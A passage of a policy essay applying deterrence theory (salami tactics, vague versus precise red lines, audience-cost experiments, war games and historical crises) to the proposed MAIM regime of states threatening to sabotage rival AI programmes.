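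More often the rival crosses the line in small steps. Suppose a strike would do the deterrer 25 units of harm, and each step the rival takes beyond the line does it 10. No single step justifies a strike, although three together would. A deterrer that foresaw all three should strike at the first, if that would also prevent the others. But it would have to defend that decision to its public and its allies when the only visible offence was trivial.

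Schelling illustrates salami tactics with a child whose parents forbid it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming almost out of sight. States do something similar when they send a convoy or an aircraft across a boundary. They call the crossing an accident if the other side objects and have a precedent if nobody does. A laboratory could automate the testing of its models, then the choice of experiments, then the design of new systems, and claim at every stage that people were still in charge.

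Making the threshold vague does not solve this problem. Schelling notes that uncertainty in a commitment often invites small challenges, because the challenger can hope it has not yet reached the real line. Where clear tripwires are impossible, he suggests acquiring a reputation for occasionally reacting when one did not have to, which he compares to placing a booby trap at random. For AI, this would mean sometimes sabotaging a project that was arguably within the rules. Laboratories would test the limits less, but their governments would also have less reason to believe that staying below the line kept them safe.

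A rival may instead take what it wants in one move, before the deterrer can react. After such a fait accompli, the deterrer must either accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it, so deterrence becomes compellence. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats crises as contests in which one state looks for gains it can make unilaterally and its adversary sets red lines to prevent them. Lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable. Even a carefully worded line can have one, for instance if it forbids one route to a capability but overlooks another, or forbids something that outsiders cannot observe. Altman and Miller, in a study of nuclear red lines, likewise look for weaknesses in each possible line that a state could exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment.

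According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which states took territory in this way, in an article published in 2017. That is far more than the number of cases in which a threat persuaded the owner to hand territory over. Before 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, conquerors often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war.

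These figures need care when applied to AI systems. Most of the recent cases involved small islands, thinly populated borderlands or mountains, according to an article in War on the Rocks. According to a review in South Asian Voices, Altman's related account of states manoeuvring around the use of force fits India and Pakistan badly, because neither hesitates to use force when it sees an opportunity. The tactic suits gains too small to be worth a war, and sudden sole possession of superintelligence would be a large gain. The closer parallel is a laboratory that quietly automates one more part of its work and then presents the change as settled.

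Altman doubts that clearer announcements are enough. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), he calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and says that tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis. A tripwire is a small force that an aggressor cannot avoid fighting, like the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be foreign inspectors in a data centre. They could not stop the owner from crossing the line, but the owner would have to deceive or expel them first, and expelling them would be the kind of sudden, visible act that salami tactics avoid. Altman also warns that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation.

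### A precise line and a vague one compared

This example shows what a deterrer gains and loses by keeping its threshold vague. Its figures are unrelated to those in the timing example. Suppose a rival can raise its AI capability to any level up to 100. Reaching level *x* is worth *x* to the rival, but if the deterrer attacks, the rival loses that gain and a further 20.

The deterrer first draws a precise line at 80, and the rival thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the deterrer is bluffing. The rival would keep almost 80 if it stopped just below the line, but would get only 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4 on average if it went on to 100, so it stops.

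Now suppose the deterrer says only that the line is somewhere between 60 and 100. The rival considers every point in that range equally likely and, because the threat is so vague, puts the chance of a bluff at 0.5. It is safe at 60. Moving to 61 would gain it 1, but there is a 1 in 40 chance that the line lies within that step and a 1 in 2 chance that the deterrer would enforce it. The rival would therefore run a 1 in 80 risk of losing 81 (the 61 it had gained and the further 20). That is an expected loss of about 1.01, slightly more than the gain, and each later step is worse still. The rival stops at 60, which is 20 levels earlier than before, even though it thinks the threat is much more likely to be a bluff.

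A more determined rival values every lower level as the cautious rival does, but level 100 is worth 200 to it, perhaps because it expects lasting supremacy. Against the precise line, going all the way is worth 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 20 = 24, so it too prefers to stop just below 80. Against the vague line, going all the way is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 20 = 90, while stopping at 60 is worth only 60, so, unlike the cautious rival, it goes all the way.

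| | Precise line at 80 | Vague line from 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bluff, in the rival's view | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Payoff from stopping at the last safe level | almost 80 | 60 |
| Cautious rival's average payoff at level 100 | 4 | 40 |
| Determined rival's average payoff at level 100 | 24 | 90 |
| Where the cautious rival stops | just below 80 | 60 |
| Where the determined rival stops | just below 80 | it goes to 100 |

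A vague line therefore restrains a cautious rival more than a precise line does, and a determined rival less. The deterrer's choice should depend on which rival it thinks it faces. Suppose it loses as much from the rival's capability as the rival gains, it loses 25 by attacking, an attack removes the capability, and the rival correctly estimates the chance of a bluff. The deterrer's average loss under the vague line is then 60 against a cautious rival and 112.5 against a determined one, compared with about 80 against either under the precise line. It should choose the vague line only if it thinks the chance of facing a determined rival is below about 0.38. The main concern behind MAIM is a state that makes a bid for dominance, which is the determined rival in this example.

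The most important of the result's several assumptions is that the rival believes the vague threat less than the precise one. If it put the chance of a bluff at 0.2 in both cases, both kinds of rival would stop at 60 under the vague line, and the deterrer would have no reason to be precise. Yet a vague line can fail even when the rival believes both threats equally, because it leaves the rival less that it can safely keep and so less reason to stop. With a 0.4 chance of a bluff in each case, the determined rival expects 68 from going to 100. It would therefore stop under the precise line, where it can safely keep 80, but not under the vague line, where it can safely keep only 60.

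The determined rival must also see a leap in value at the top. If every level were worth twice as much to it as to the cautious rival, it would stop at 65 under the vague line, and ambiguity would restrain it further too. The same leap matters in Powell's theory of preventive war. People who expect AI progress to stay gradual therefore have less reason to worry about a vague line.

The range cannot be too wide, either. If the line might lie anywhere from 40 to 120, each step adds so little risk that even the cautious rival goes to 90, beyond the precise line, and accepts a nearly one-in-three chance of attack. Finally, the attack must destroy what the rival has built. If it only inflicted a loss of 20 and left the programme intact, a cautious rival would go to 100 whichever line it faced.

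### Leaving something to chance

The 0.5 chance for the vague line reflects an old suspicion of threats that a state "may" act. Schelling (1980, first published 1960) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a state should as a rule threaten that it will act. If it says only that it may, it admits that it has kept the decision for itself. Its opponent can then guess that it will choose not to act when the time comes, to avoid harm to itself, and if it does nothing, it confirms the guess.

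He allows one important exception, the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener may or may not act and the outcome is partly beyond its control. A confrontation between nuclear powers raises the danger of a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre, any of which could start a war that neither side chose. The opponent need only believe that governments in a crisis sometimes lose control of events, not that anyone would start such a war deliberately.

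Schelling therefore describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, with two adversaries roped together on it, rather than as a cliff edge where a leader can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Limited military moves are steps down the slope. He saw American forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each of which might or might not set off a general war, with the daily odds rising as an invader passed from one to the next.

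A threat of this kind has some practical advantages over a threat of certain war. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty risk of disaster and its opponent cannot or will not stop, the state still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of escaping disaster. A state that had threatened certain disaster would have to cause it or be exposed as a bluffer. One escape also doesn't discredit the threat, just as surviving a turn at Russian roulette doesn't prove the game safe.

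A small risk suits compellence particularly well, because the pressure has to continue until the opponent gives way. Schelling imagines a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week of delay. Over ten weeks this adds up to a little under 10 per cent, and over a year to about 41 per cent. The opponent has time to comply but a strong reason not to take too long. A larger weekly risk could bring on the disaster before anybody could back down.

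The danger has to be real, so a government must do something that makes both sides less sure they can keep control. Announcing a new percentage cannot raise the risk of war. The idea still has supporters, and an essay in War Room, published by the US Army War College, recommends it for deterring China.

MAIM's escalation ladder partly resembles Schelling's series of tripwires. A cyberattack on a data centre might spread to other systems or provoke a response nobody had planned for, and a physical strike would be riskier still. But sabotage is deliberate. A government that says it may disable a laboratory can still choose not to, and Schelling distrusted threats of that sort. Chance plays a part only after the attack, in how the rival responds, and it endangers both sides.

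The method also works only if the rival can escape the danger by stopping. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of a race to AGI, finds that a state cannot escape the hazards of AI this way. In a nuclear standoff with credible retaliation, a state that waits survives, and the more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike. In the model's AI race, a state that holds back is dominated if the leader succeeds and suffers the same catastrophe if the leader loses control. Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore gives neither side a reason to slow down. A threat of sabotage might give them one if it came with a believable assurance that a state that stopped would be spared.

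### Ambiguity on the rival's side

The rival can also create ambiguity by hiding how far its AI programme has progressed. The best-known formal work on strategic ambiguity concerns this kind of concealment and offers little direct guidance on whether a deterrer should keep its own red line vague.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large armed power facing a small one that may or may not have acquired advanced weapons. The small power can pay for a weapons programme, which might fail, and can then admit or refuse inspectors. The large power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that will attack in any case, or an opportunist that will attack only if it thinks the small power is weak. There is also a small chance that the small power has a leader who might pass weapons to terrorists.

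If inspections always reveal whether a small power has weapons, being unarmed invites attack from opportunists, so it tries to arm. If it can refuse inspections, an opportunist has to consider that it may already be armed. This doubt provides some of the deterrence that weapons would, so the small power is less likely to buy them. Saddam Hussein seems to have reasoned this way when he refused to dispel the suspicion that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction, fearing that the truth would embolden his enemies.

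The drawback of such doubt is that some opportunists attack a state that turns out to be armed. Whether ambiguity is worth that risk depends largely on how expensive the weapons are relative to their usefulness and their chance of success. If they are very expensive, the small power will not arm even under inspection, so ambiguity gains the large power nothing. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and an opportunist would rather know. When the cost is between these extremes, every type of large power can be better off leaving the matter unclear.

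In the model, the large power can also send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. A tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, always increases the risk that the small power will arm. A conciliatory message reduces that risk, but only if the small power does not think the sender is too likely to be a hawk.

How this result applies to AI depends on what would provoke an attack. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist attacks a weak state, whereas a state practising MAIM would attack a programme that had become too strong. A rival that exaggerated its progress would then be inviting sabotage. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state facing one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would strike pre-emptively if the state were becoming strong. Whether the state does best to stay ambiguous depends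 on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. A government with an AI programme could easily be in this position. If one rival demanded proof that the programme was below its threshold, the government might have to reveal its weakness to the other.

### What "ambiguous but credible" has to mean

Advocates of a vague threshold, including Hendrycks and Khoja, who propose starting with one, need it to be both ambiguous and credible. Schelling writes that keeping an enemy guessing may make sense as long as the enemy is not guessing about one's own motivation. A threshold can therefore be both if the rival is unsure exactly where the trigger is but has little doubt that it exists and that crossing it will bring a response.

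In the numerical example, this means keeping the range from 60 to 100 while persuading the rival that the threat is no more likely to be a bluff than a precise one. At a bluff chance of 0.2, the vague line holds both the cautious and the determined rival at 60. This is difficult to achieve, because vagueness about where the line is tends to create doubt about whether the deterrer will respond. A leader who has never said where the line is can always decide later that the rival has not reached it, and the rival knows this. Yet to stop the determined rival with a vague line, the deterrer must convince it that the chance of a response is at least 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the precise line.

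Words alone are unlikely to achieve that, so the deterrer would need costly preparations or a reputation for carrying out its threats. It would also have to make clear where the danger begins, as part of assuring its rival. For instance, a government might tell its rival that it has built the means to disable a data centre. It might promise to leave alone any laboratory where AI only assists the researchers, but warn that it will act at some point between that stage and full automation.

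## Experiments, war games and simulations

The models of timing and wording rest on assumptions about people that researchers can test. A public threat commits a leader only if the public would punish the leader for abandoning it, and a vague threat is weaker than a precise one only if people perceive it as weaker. Historical cases are a poor test of these assumptions, because leaders who expect punishment avoid making the threats that would lead to it. Survey researchers therefore invent a crisis, describe it to many people, vary one detail at random and compare the answers.

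### What voters punish

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, found the first direct evidence of audience costs using survey experiments. A sample of American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he said American forces would push the invaders back but did nothing when they carried on. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the second president. It rose further when he had escalated before backing down, as Fearon's model supposes, and politically active people disapproved especially strongly.

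On this evidence, a president who only described a red line for AI in a speech would risk less by dropping it than one who had also moved forces into place.

Tomz compared an empty threat with no threat, so his respondents may have disliked the broken word or the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the second reaction a belligerence cost, and ran an experiment to separate it from punishment for inconsistency. In an invented example, 60 per cent of people approve of a president who makes no threat and stays out, 52 per cent of one who threatens and then fights, and 44 per cent of one who threatens and backs down. The president who backs down loses 16 points, but 8 of them come from making the threat, so keeping his word would save only the other 8.

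Only those last 8 points commit him to carrying out the threat. If half of the 20 that a leader stood to lose in the timing example were punishment for belligerence, the public threat would no longer stop the late rival. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about consistency, and that this depends a good deal on who the leader's supporters are. Hawks tend to mind inconsistency, and doves mind belligerence about as much. A threat to sabotage a foreign laboratory would therefore bind a president with hawkish supporters more tightly than one whose voters disliked the idea from the start.

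Voters may also be judging a leader's competence. A president who threatens an invader and then watches the invasion succeed looks incompetent as well as inconsistent. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, argue that earlier surveys did not separate these impressions, and that perceived incompetence accounts for most of the penalty. In a post for the blog Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), one of the two considers the theory alongside American threats against North Korea, which kept developing nuclear weapons and showed little sign of taking the threats seriously.

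If they are right, the penalty for failing to carry out a threat over AI would depend on the circumstances. Suppose a president has promised to disable any laboratory that lets AI systems take over its research, and the intelligence agencies then cannot agree whether one has. Many voters would probably think it sensible to hold back, so the president could do so without losing much support. That makes an unnecessary attack less likely, but a rival that understands this has a reason to keep the evidence unclear.

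Voters also seem to punish leaders who break promises of restraint. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that an American president lost support both for backing out of a threat and for entering a conflict after promising to stay out, though he lost more for backing out. A leader who publicly promised to leave laboratories below the threshold alone would therefore lose some support at home for breaking that promise, but less than for failing to carry out the threat against laboratories that crossed it.

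A penalty for backing down also has to be larger than the penalty for going ahead, or it won't commit a leader to carrying out the threat. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck criticised Tomz for leaving out this comparison and ran two large experiments that measured a president's approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. For a red line on an AI programme, the comparison would be between backing down and striking a data centre, and voters' reaction to a strike might depend on whether the other side retaliated.

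### The objection from history

In 2011 the political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Their main explanation was that leaders seldom make threats that clearly commit them, because they consider such threats imprudent. They also thought that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said, and that voters care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. They added that authoritarian governments do not understand democratic politics in the way the theory requires. Audience costs played a minor part in a few cases, and in those the public was already hawkish.

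The president in Tomz's scenario says plainly what he will do. If real presidents say only that "all options are on the table", the experiment has measured public disapproval for backing down from a kind of threat they do not make. This is a serious problem for applying the survey results to AI.

The usual reply is that the theory predicts few recorded punishments. If backing down is damaging, leaders will make explicit threats only when they mean them, and rivals will usually give way before anyone has to be punished. This reply has some merit, but it does little to support the case for public AI thresholds. Leaders avoid committing themselves over territory and alliances, as Reiter also found, so they will presumably avoid it over data centres too.

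Another reply is to infer the costs from what states have done. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* fits a model of repeated crises to actual disputes and estimates a separate audience cost for each country, without using democracy as a stand-in. States with higher costs start more disputes, because they can count on being committed once a crisis begins and on the opponent backing down. Overall, though, higher costs lead to more peace. Unlike survey results, these estimates come from real behaviour. But the method assumes that states play roughly the game in the model, so it is better at showing how large audience costs would have to be to explain the disputes than at showing that they exist.

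The first of these findings is a little worrying when applied to AI, because a government that could commit itself firmly might announce more red lines, including some against developments it would otherwise have tolerated.

### When the threat is vague

If leaders mostly make vague threats, a useful experiment should vary the wording. In a survey experiment on nuclear threats, 1,001 American adults read about a fictional president who had learned that North Korea was about to use chemical weapons. One group read that he announced only what he had learned. In the second group's version, he added that the response would be devastating and that every military option was open. In the third, he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. Two days later in the story, North Korea attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded with either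 nuclear or conventional weapons.

When a president made a vague threat and then used conventional weapons, his approval was statistically indistinguishable from that of a president who had made no threat, while an explicit nuclear threat clearly lowered it. After the vague threat, respondents also approved less of a nuclear response than of a conventional one, so the president would have lost support by following through. Neither kind of threat increased support for using nuclear weapons. Among voters, at least, a vague threat did not create the commitment trap that Sagan had warned of.

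In this story, backing down meant attacking North Korea with lesser weapons, whereas Tomz's president did nothing. The story is therefore a better guide than Tomz's to MAIM, whose escalation ladder includes many lesser measures. A president who had hinted at bombing a data centre could disable it with a cyberattack instead and would probably face little public penalty for the change. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had already found that leaders who made explicit threats could reduce the penalty by doing something milder, such as ordering air strikes or sanctions instead of an invasion.

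A threat that a state can abandon without penalty should be less believable, as the earlier comparison of a precise line with a vague one assumed. A further survey by the nuclear experiment's researchers bears on this assumption. It asked 151 Americans how likely various responses were after each threat, and they thought nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit one, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

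If rivals interpreted threats as the survey's respondents did, vagueness would damage credibility less than in that example, and the case for a vague red line would be stronger. But a survey of 151 people can miss a moderate difference, and the respondents were judging their own president. A foreign government deciding whether to risk its largest AI laboratory would presumably listen more carefully, and might know how little the president stood to lose.

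*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Chinese respondents disapproved of inaction more when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. The government could also raise approval by justifying restraint now with the promise of success later. The respondents were internet users surveyed between October 2015 and March 2016, according to Weiss's article for Good Authority, *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*.

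A government that gains popularity from tough talk will talk tough whether or not it means to act. By Fearon's reasoning, foreign governments then learn almost nothing from what it says. If Beijing warned vaguely against "reckless" AI projects, American officials would need other evidence, such as military preparations or a private message, before deciding whether a red line existed.

None of these experiments varied how early the leader made the threat. In each, he makes it during an existing dispute, and respondents learn within minutes whether he kept his word. A threshold for AI might stand for years before a rival approached it. By then voters might have forgotten it, or the leader who announced it might have left office, and a successor could disown it with little political damage. The surveys therefore probably overstate how strongly an early threat would commit a leader. They don't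 measure the size of that overstatement, so it is unclear whether credibility would grow by the 26 percentage points that justified waiting in the timing example.

### How the threatened side reacts

Under MAIM, the United States and China would each try to deter the other. It therefore matters whether a Chinese leader can commit himself by making a public threat, which Fearon had suggested would be harder for dictatorships. In *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, Li and Chen (2021) addressed this question with a series of survey experiments in China. In the working-paper version, which involved 5,375 adults, empty threats drew substantial disapproval of the government because people worried about the country's international reputation. Interviews and similar evidence suggested that citizens had several ways of expressing their disapproval.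 These findings do not establish whether that disapproval would change the policy of a government that cannot be voted out.

The threatened side also has to recognise that a leader who backs down would suffer at home. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, put 1,404 Americans in the threatened side's position, and the participants correctly recognised this. They rated the audience cost, and the credibility of the threat, about equally for a democracy and a dictatorship. This only partly answers Snyder and Borghard's doubt about whether the target understands the mechanism, because their doubt concerned authoritarian governments listening to democracies, and Takei and colleagues tested people in a democracy.

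A target can believe a threat and still become more stubborn because of it. The best evidence comes from Chubb (2024), *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, which surveyed people closer to power than the usual respondents: 799 analysts, former officials and policy advisers in the United States, Britain, Australia and six Indo-Pacific countries. Chubb had run a similar experiment on ordinary citizens in 11 countries in 2022. The experts first considered a crisis that the governments were handling privately. Chubb then added Chinese public opinion to the scenario and asked them again.

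While the crisis was private, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. Once it was public, they and the British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimate of China's resolve, as audience-cost theory would predict. But the publicity was more likely to push experts towards approving a military response and standing firm under economic punishment than towards caution and compromise. In the timing example, this corresponds to raising both *p*, the believed chance of an attack, and *b*, the loss from giving way. Because the publicity came second, some of the hardening may reflect a worsening crisis.

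Governments can add to this pressure themselves. A study in China by Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, found that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to take tough action. Chinese leaders would probably denounce an American ultimatum about a Chinese laboratory.

Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested what might make de-escalation acceptable to them. Accepting UN mediation helped, as did stressing the economic costs of war, appealing to China's peaceful identity, or threatening Japan with economic sanctions instead of force. American military threats risked making the public more hostile. This supports Kurizaki's case for private threats and suggests that a state that must make its threats publicly should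 give its rival a respectable reason to stop, such as an international agreement on automated research that applied to both countries.

The power that makes a state's threats believable also makes its promises of restraint harder to believe. In another survey experiment, Americans read about a confrontation with China, in versions that varied China's relative strength and past conduct. The results supported the view that a powerful state can give credible assurances if it has left alone those who complied with its earlier demands. No state has that record with AI programmes, so the first government to set a threshold would have to rely on its reputation from other disputes.

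All of this evidence comes from people responding to invented crises with nothing at stake. Real leaders have advisers and secret intelligence, and they have to live with the consequences of their decisions. They may also misjudge their voters. A president who believed that backing down would be politically ruinous could order an attack, even though the nuclear experiment suggests that the public would not have punished them for backing down.

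### Games about AI

Unlike survey respondents, who react to a single step, players in a war game have to deal with each other. They can conceal their own projects, sabotage others' and misread what happens next. Several groups have run games about AI competition, but none of these games yet tests thresholds.

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for an international moratorium on advanced AI development. Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects slowed but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he calls his sample limited. Mutual sabotage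 is also the dominant outcome in a game-theoretic model from RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

Abecassis calls this pattern stable, and it is in the sense that the players settled into it. By the standards of this comparison, the result is mixed. The race slowed, which MAIM's proponents would welcome. But sabotage became routine, and neither side stayed below any threshold the other would have recognised as a red line.

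The timing example shows why players might behave this way. Suppose the programme is worth 30 to the rival, and sabotage only delays it, so that the rival loses 6. Early in the programme, with 10 still to spend, a rival that is certain of sabotage still gains 30 − 6 − 10 = 14 by going on, so no announcement of sabotage will stop it, however early or clear. To deter it, the other side would have to threaten something much worse than sabotage, and Abecassis expects MAIM to drift towards such threats.

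The outcome therefore depends on how much damage sabotage does, which the referee of a tabletop game has to decide. Abecassis expects the damage to be modest, because developers watch a training run closely and can return to the last sound version. He also cites Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A referee who agrees with him will produce games in which sabotage fails to stop anyone, while one who shares Hendrycks and Khoja's view of how exposed data centres are might see players give up. Abecassis also does not report whether either side announced a threshold before it attacked, so his games are evidence about sabotage and only indirectly about warnings.

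*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which RAND published in April 2026, introduces Breakwater, a game in which the United States and China compete to develop artificial general intelligence. Each country may attack parts of the other's AI industry by cyberattack, military force or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft. The designers want to learn under what conditions players resort to such attacks, how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

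A government that thinks the decisive moment is ten years away has time to issue a warning and wait for a reply. If it thinks the moment is six months away, it may see a warning only as giving its rival time to prepare. A single surprising result could therefore make it harder to maintain a threshold that both sides accepted when they expected slow progress, even if neither side's intentions have changed.

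Breakwater also allows for attacks meant to secure the attacker's own lead. This motive is close to the one that Burdette and Demelash thought more likely to start a preventive war. Staying below a threshold does not protect a state from such an attacker.

RAND rightly presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. It does not list announced thresholds among the game's questions, although they could be one of the steadying factors it is looking for. Breakwater therefore has not yet tested whether a warning makes these attacks less likely.

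*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), by Predd, Chessen and Smith, describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during a crisis and had to judge technical claims about China's AI programme. A government would have to judge similar claims before enforcing any red line. Even if the red line were precisely worded, the government would still have to argue about whether the evidence was good enough.

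In the other exercise, players were on the side under attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China stirred up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack, and could not work out who was responsible in time to respond usefully.

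The confusion among RAND's players is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback, in which a rival that did not learn the threshold through talks learns it from the first acts of sabotage. A government that confused might blame domestic protesters or retaliate against the wrong country, and it would not know which part of its programme had prompted the sabotage. It could learn the threshold from covert sabotage only if a message came with it, which is a point in favour of communicating the threshold beforehand. However, RAND's scenario involved a broad campaign of disruption, and a single attack on one training run might be easier to interpret.

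Seven games is a respectable number by the standards of the field. A review in War on the Rocks found that most war games described as analytic had too few runs, no proper control games and no adequate measure of statistical significance. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly says that the belief that military AI will undermine deterrence rests more on illustrative games than on tests. Another contributor to War on the Rocks defends small games, arguing that when people play only once or twice, their reasons are more useful than the result, and a good debriefing brings those reasons out. A debriefing could reveal, for example, that players had ignored a red line because they thought it was an empty threat.

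Measuring the effect of a red line would require running the same war game about AI many times, with a precise line announced early in some runs, a vague or late one in others, and none in the rest. Officials with the right experience are too few and too busy for that. AI systems could play instead, and cheaply. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used them to play two nuclear-armed states with a long and bitter border dispute, but they say that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Until that is understood, the results of many runs might reflect the models' training more than how Washington or Beijing would respond to a warning.

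## The record: early and late warnings in military crises

Past crises show how real leaders responded to real warnings, which surveys and war games cannot do. But they are a biased sample. If an early warning leads a rival to quietly drop a plan, there is no crisis and historians may never learn of the plan, whereas a failed warning may be followed by a war that historians study closely.

### Why the record overcounts failures

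HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a Dutch report on how analysts assess deterrence, points out that a state that holds back may also never have meant to attack. Even in visible crises, it is hard to judge whether deterrence worked. In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another against attack, and judged that the defender had succeeded in 34. Lebow and Stein (1990) re-examined the cases, accepted only ten as valid, and found at most two successes. They were confident of only one, in which an American threat kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett objected that the United States had threatened only to cut off aid.

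Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that the two pairs disagreed about which crises to include as well as how to read documents. Lebow and Stein had kept the crises in which both sides' threats were believable, and a late threat is least likely to work in those crises. A state that expects resistance and still challenges its opponent must badly want what is in dispute, because states that want it less have already backed out.

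Studying only crises can lead someone to recommend the worse policy. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to cross a line, 80 of them opportunists and 20 determined. A firm early warning stops all the opportunists. The 20 determined governments still provoke crises, and a second warning at that stage stops 2 of them, so late warnings seem to work 10 per cent of the time. Without an early warning, all 100 governments provoke crises, and a late warning stops 70 opportunists and 2 determined governments, a success rate of 72 per cent. But 28 governments then cross the line, compared with 18 when there was an early warning.

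Fearon found the same pattern within the crisis of July 1914. Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, and a smaller chance that Britain would fight. Russia's mobilisation soon convinced him that it would fight, but did not stop him, because he had accepted that risk when he backed Austria. Britain's signals were less convincing but came closer to working. Soon after the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, finally spoke plainly on 29 July, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint. By then the Austrians were too committed to change course quickly. Fearon thinks a firmer British signal some days earlier might well have worked even if the Germans had only half believed it, because they could have backed off more easily before the armies mobilised.

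He also suggests that the Gulf War of 1991 arguably came about because the United States made no serious threat on Kuwait's behalf before Iraq invaded in August 1990. The United States later demanded that Iraq withdraw and backed the demand with an enormous army, but Iraq stayed, so the Americans and their allies drove its forces out.

### What the counts show

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) is the best count of threats between states. It covers 210 compellent threats, in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 cases (41.4 per cent), a little above the 35 per cent that Downes drew from earlier studies.

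| Threats made | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| With a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without one | 48 | 12.5% |
| By the side with higher military spending | 163 | 36.2% |
| By the side with lower military spending | 47 | 59.6% |
| By a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18.2% |
| Without that nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| By democracies | 65 | 40.0% |
| By other states | 145 | 42.1% |

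The largest gap is between threats made with a show of force, such as mobilising troops or holding conspicuous manoeuvres, and threats made without one. Whether the threatening state was a democracy made almost no difference. Sechser takes these two results as a reason to doubt Fearon's preference for tying hands over sinking costs. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* also finds little evidence that democracies threaten more effectively, and notes that the older datasets behind that belief contain few threats of any kind.

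For AI, this would favour visible preparations over speeches. However, the table compares one factor at a time, and a government that cares strongly about a dispute is more likely both to mobilise and to get its way. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* used more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970, and it casts doubt on theories of both hand-tying and cost-sinking signals.

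Stronger states did worse, which is odd. Sechser argues that targets give way less readily to a powerful challenger because they expect it to make more demands later. Another possible explanation is that weak states make demands only when they are confident of success, while strong states can risk making demands that fail.

We can learn little about early thresholds from Sechser's figures, because he counted demands for change and left out warnings not to act. He also excluded threats with unclear demands, since a target might defy such a threat only because it had misunderstood it. His data therefore cannot show whether precise threats work better than vague ones. Great powers also seldom threatened each other. In only 20 of the 242 pairs of states in the data are both states great powers, as the United States and China would be in a contest over AI.

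### Warnings that came after the decision

Korea in 1950 is the standard example of a warning that arrived too late. North Korea invaded the South in June, and by the end of September an American-led United Nations force had driven its army back to the 38th parallel, the old border. In the early hours of 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou told him that if American troops crossed the parallel, China would not stand by and would "take charge". Panikkar replied that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, and that Delhi would need eighteen to do anything useful. Zhou said that was the Americans' affair.

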